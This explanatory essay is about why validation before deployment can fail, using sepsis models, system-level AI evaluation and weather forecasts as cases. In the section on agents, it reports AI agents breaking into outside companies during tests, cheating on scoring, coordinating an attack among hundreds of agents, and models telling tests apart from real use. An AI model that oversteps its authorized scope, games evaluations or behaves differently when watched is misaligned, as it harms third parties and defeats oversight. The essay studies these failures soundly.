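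Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the study's alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them (12%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).

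The new patients may explain part of the difference, but the researchers also labeled sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained on these labels learns partly to predict what clinicians have already noticed. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because Epic and the researchers were using different definitions.

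Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, show how much the answer depends on which predictions count. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the same university:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Those made before clinicians ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 |

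The model and the hospital are the same in all three rows. The first figure looks excellent, but it includes scores calculated after everybody knew that the patient was ill. The last figure is closest to what a doctor wants from an early warning, and it is slightly worse than guessing. Predictions made that early are also based on less data, which may explain some of the drop.

### The second version

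Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own records. The company's claims about this version were more accurate. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 patient visits to four health systems. The new version performed better than the old one at all four.

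Most alerts were wrong despite a good AUC, because sepsis is rare. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The required threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms than it expected.

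The old version's AUC had also varied between sites, from 0.65 to 0.84. A hospital at the top of that range could have tested the model carefully and reasonably concluded that it worked, even though the same test elsewhere would have led to the opposite conclusion. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital run its own validation. All four sites had adapted the new version to their own patients, so the study does not show how well it works without this adaptation.

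Even within one hospital system, the result depends on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the new version in Massachusetts in which clinicians did not see its scores. Across the same 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under one common in research and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. The margins of error are about 0.01, so chance does not explain the differences. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

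Perhaps none of these definitions matches what clinicians need. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under the common research definition. A model that predicted this onset perfectly two hours ahead could therefore still warn clinicians five hours after they would have started antibiotics.

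Few researchers have measured whether sepsis warning systems benefit patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of the 11 studies it reviewed looked at outcomes in actual use. One of the better-known systems is TREWS. In a study of about 590,000 patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours. But the clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

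Randomized trials avoid this problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which a warning flag combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, versus 22.5 in the other group. The trial tested the whole arrangement, including the pharmacist, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model's accuracy.

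### When success looks like failure

Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, its accuracy becomes harder to judge from patient outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill if nobody intervened. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 30 of these cases. The hospital's records then show 10 ill patients among 100 alerts, so the share of correct alerts appears to be 10% instead of 40%, and more effective treatment would make it appear even lower.

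*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model's predictions can look accurate because of the harm they cause. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, those patients do badly, as predicted. The AUC after deployment, whether high or falling, therefore doesn't prove whether a model is helping patients.

The research definition of sepsis requires that a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient might then count as a case that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although the number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

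A silent run like the one in Massachusetts avoids these effects, but it ends when clinicians start to use the model. After that, as *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* explains, a hospital could hide the model's output for a random sample of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. This would give a fair estimate, but hiding the output becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the model, because the patients in the sample might receive worse care.

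Hospitals cannot rely on a model's original validation alone, because treatments, patients and ways of recording data change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most clinical AI tools are not systematically re-evaluated after hospitals start using them.

### From a model to a deployed system

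The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar problem for general-purpose AI. It concludes that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. One reason it gives is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The report is a review of other research, and it states this conclusion without estimating how far off the tests are.

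One reason for the gap is that users meet a whole system, not just a model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is everything built around it (such as instructions, memory and tools) and C is the context, including who uses it and who supervises it. They imagine two medical assistants with the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately. The other has instructions to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. A test of the model alone gives the same result for both, so it can't show which of them is safer.

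To find out how much S matters, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models four sets of instructions and had two people rate 180 conversations. Among other things, the raters scored from 0 to 2 how well the model helped users check its answers. Instructions to provide such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets. There were only about 15 conversations for each combination of model and instructions, but a change from 0.42 to 2.00 is too large to be explained by the small samples. A developer who saw the instructions work for Claude Opus 4.7 would have been wrong to expect the same from GPT-4o.

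They also examined 16 well-known benchmarks and found that none scored whether a system helps its users check answers. Their list of desirable qualities comes mainly from research on how people interact with computers, and they accept that a list from another field would reveal different gaps.

The formula supports only the conclusion that good results for M alone do not establish good behaviour for the whole system. Bad results for M can still be a reason not to use it. For example, a model that often gives dangerous advice in tests is a poor choice for most medical assistants. Developers can also test the complete system, in which case they know S and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about C.

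### Agents outside their authorized scope

Several incidents in 2026 involved *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. In July, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. These failures occurred during tests, outside ordinary use, and the developers had not meant the agents to reach real systems.

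Earlier tests had given partial warnings. In February, OpenAI had started to treat its newest coding model as highly capable in cybersecurity, as a precaution, so the ability to carry out attacks was no surprise. There was also some evidence that an agent might attack something without being asked, since a model cheated in many of the attempts METR measured in June. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. In hindsight, this resembles the cheating in the earlier tests, but no one can infer from cheating on a programming task how likely a break-in is.

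The number of agents also matters. If one agent in 1,000 would attempt something like this, a test of 300 agents would have a 74% chance of finding nothing. A run of 1,200 agents, the number METR reports for the July test, would have a 70% chance of at least one attempt. These figures assume that agents act independently, but the agents in the July test did not. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A test of single agents could not have measured how such behaviour spreads.

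Other tests did measure unrequested attacks directly. The Next Web reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The tests were useful here because one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a model always stays within its limits. But since this version was shelved, nobody will observe how it would have behaved in public use, or be able to check how well the tests predicted that behavior. Over time, records of public use cover mostly the models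 that passed, so they can't be used to work out how many of the rejected ones would have been harmless.

### Weather forecasts

People can use a machine-learned weather model with confidence although nobody has proved that it will be right tomorrow. The target function maps the present state of the atmosphere to its state a few hours later. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, learned from about 40 years of reconstructed weather. It takes the weather now and six hours ago, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

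Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their weather model, GraphCast, on years later than those in its training data. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own machine-learned model into daily operation alongside its physics-based one.

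Each forecast gets a score once the weather has happened. Meteorologists call this "verification", although it takes place after the outcome is known. It doesn't guarantee the next forecast, but it limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose the share of wrong rain forecasts jumps from 10% to 20%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent outcomes are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, and so to detect the change. How long that takes depends on how quickly outcomes arrive:

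| System | Outcomes | Time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rain forecasts for 1,000 places | 1,000 a day | 1 day |
| Hospital alerts | 5 a day | about 5 months |
| Five-year risk predictions, 5 a day | 5 a day, after a five-year wait | about 5 years and 5 months |

(The figures are invented. Real forecasts for neighbouring places tend to be wrong together, so detection would take longer than a day.)

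Scoring can replace advance verification only if feedback arrives this promptly, because accuracy on changed data cannot in general be estimated without new labels. The errors made in the meantime must also be tolerable. A wrong forecast for Tuesday usually does little harm, and forecasters can compare the learned model with the physics-based one before they issue a warning. An agent that breaks into another company may do its worst damage the first time, and scoring it the next day does not undo the damage.

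Conditions must also change slowly compared with the time it takes to collect the scores. The laws of physics do not change, and the climate and measuring instruments usually change slowly enough to allow retraining. Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast on more recent years improved its forecasts. By contrast, a language model's users, tools and instructions can all change within a week. Weather forecasts also do not affect the weather. People may take umbrellas because a model predicts rain, but this does not change whether it rains, so the record avoids the problem that complicates hospital alerts.

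Even here, the average score is little evidence of how well a model forecasts the rarest events. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all storms of categories 3 to 5 from a model's training data and then asked it to forecast category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The risk of such errors is therefore greatest for events unlike any on record in any region.

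*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness. For record heat, cold and wind, the physics-based forecast did better than several learned models that often beat it on ordinary days. Records make up a tiny share of all forecasts, so a model can have the best average score and still predict a record heatwave less accurately than another model.
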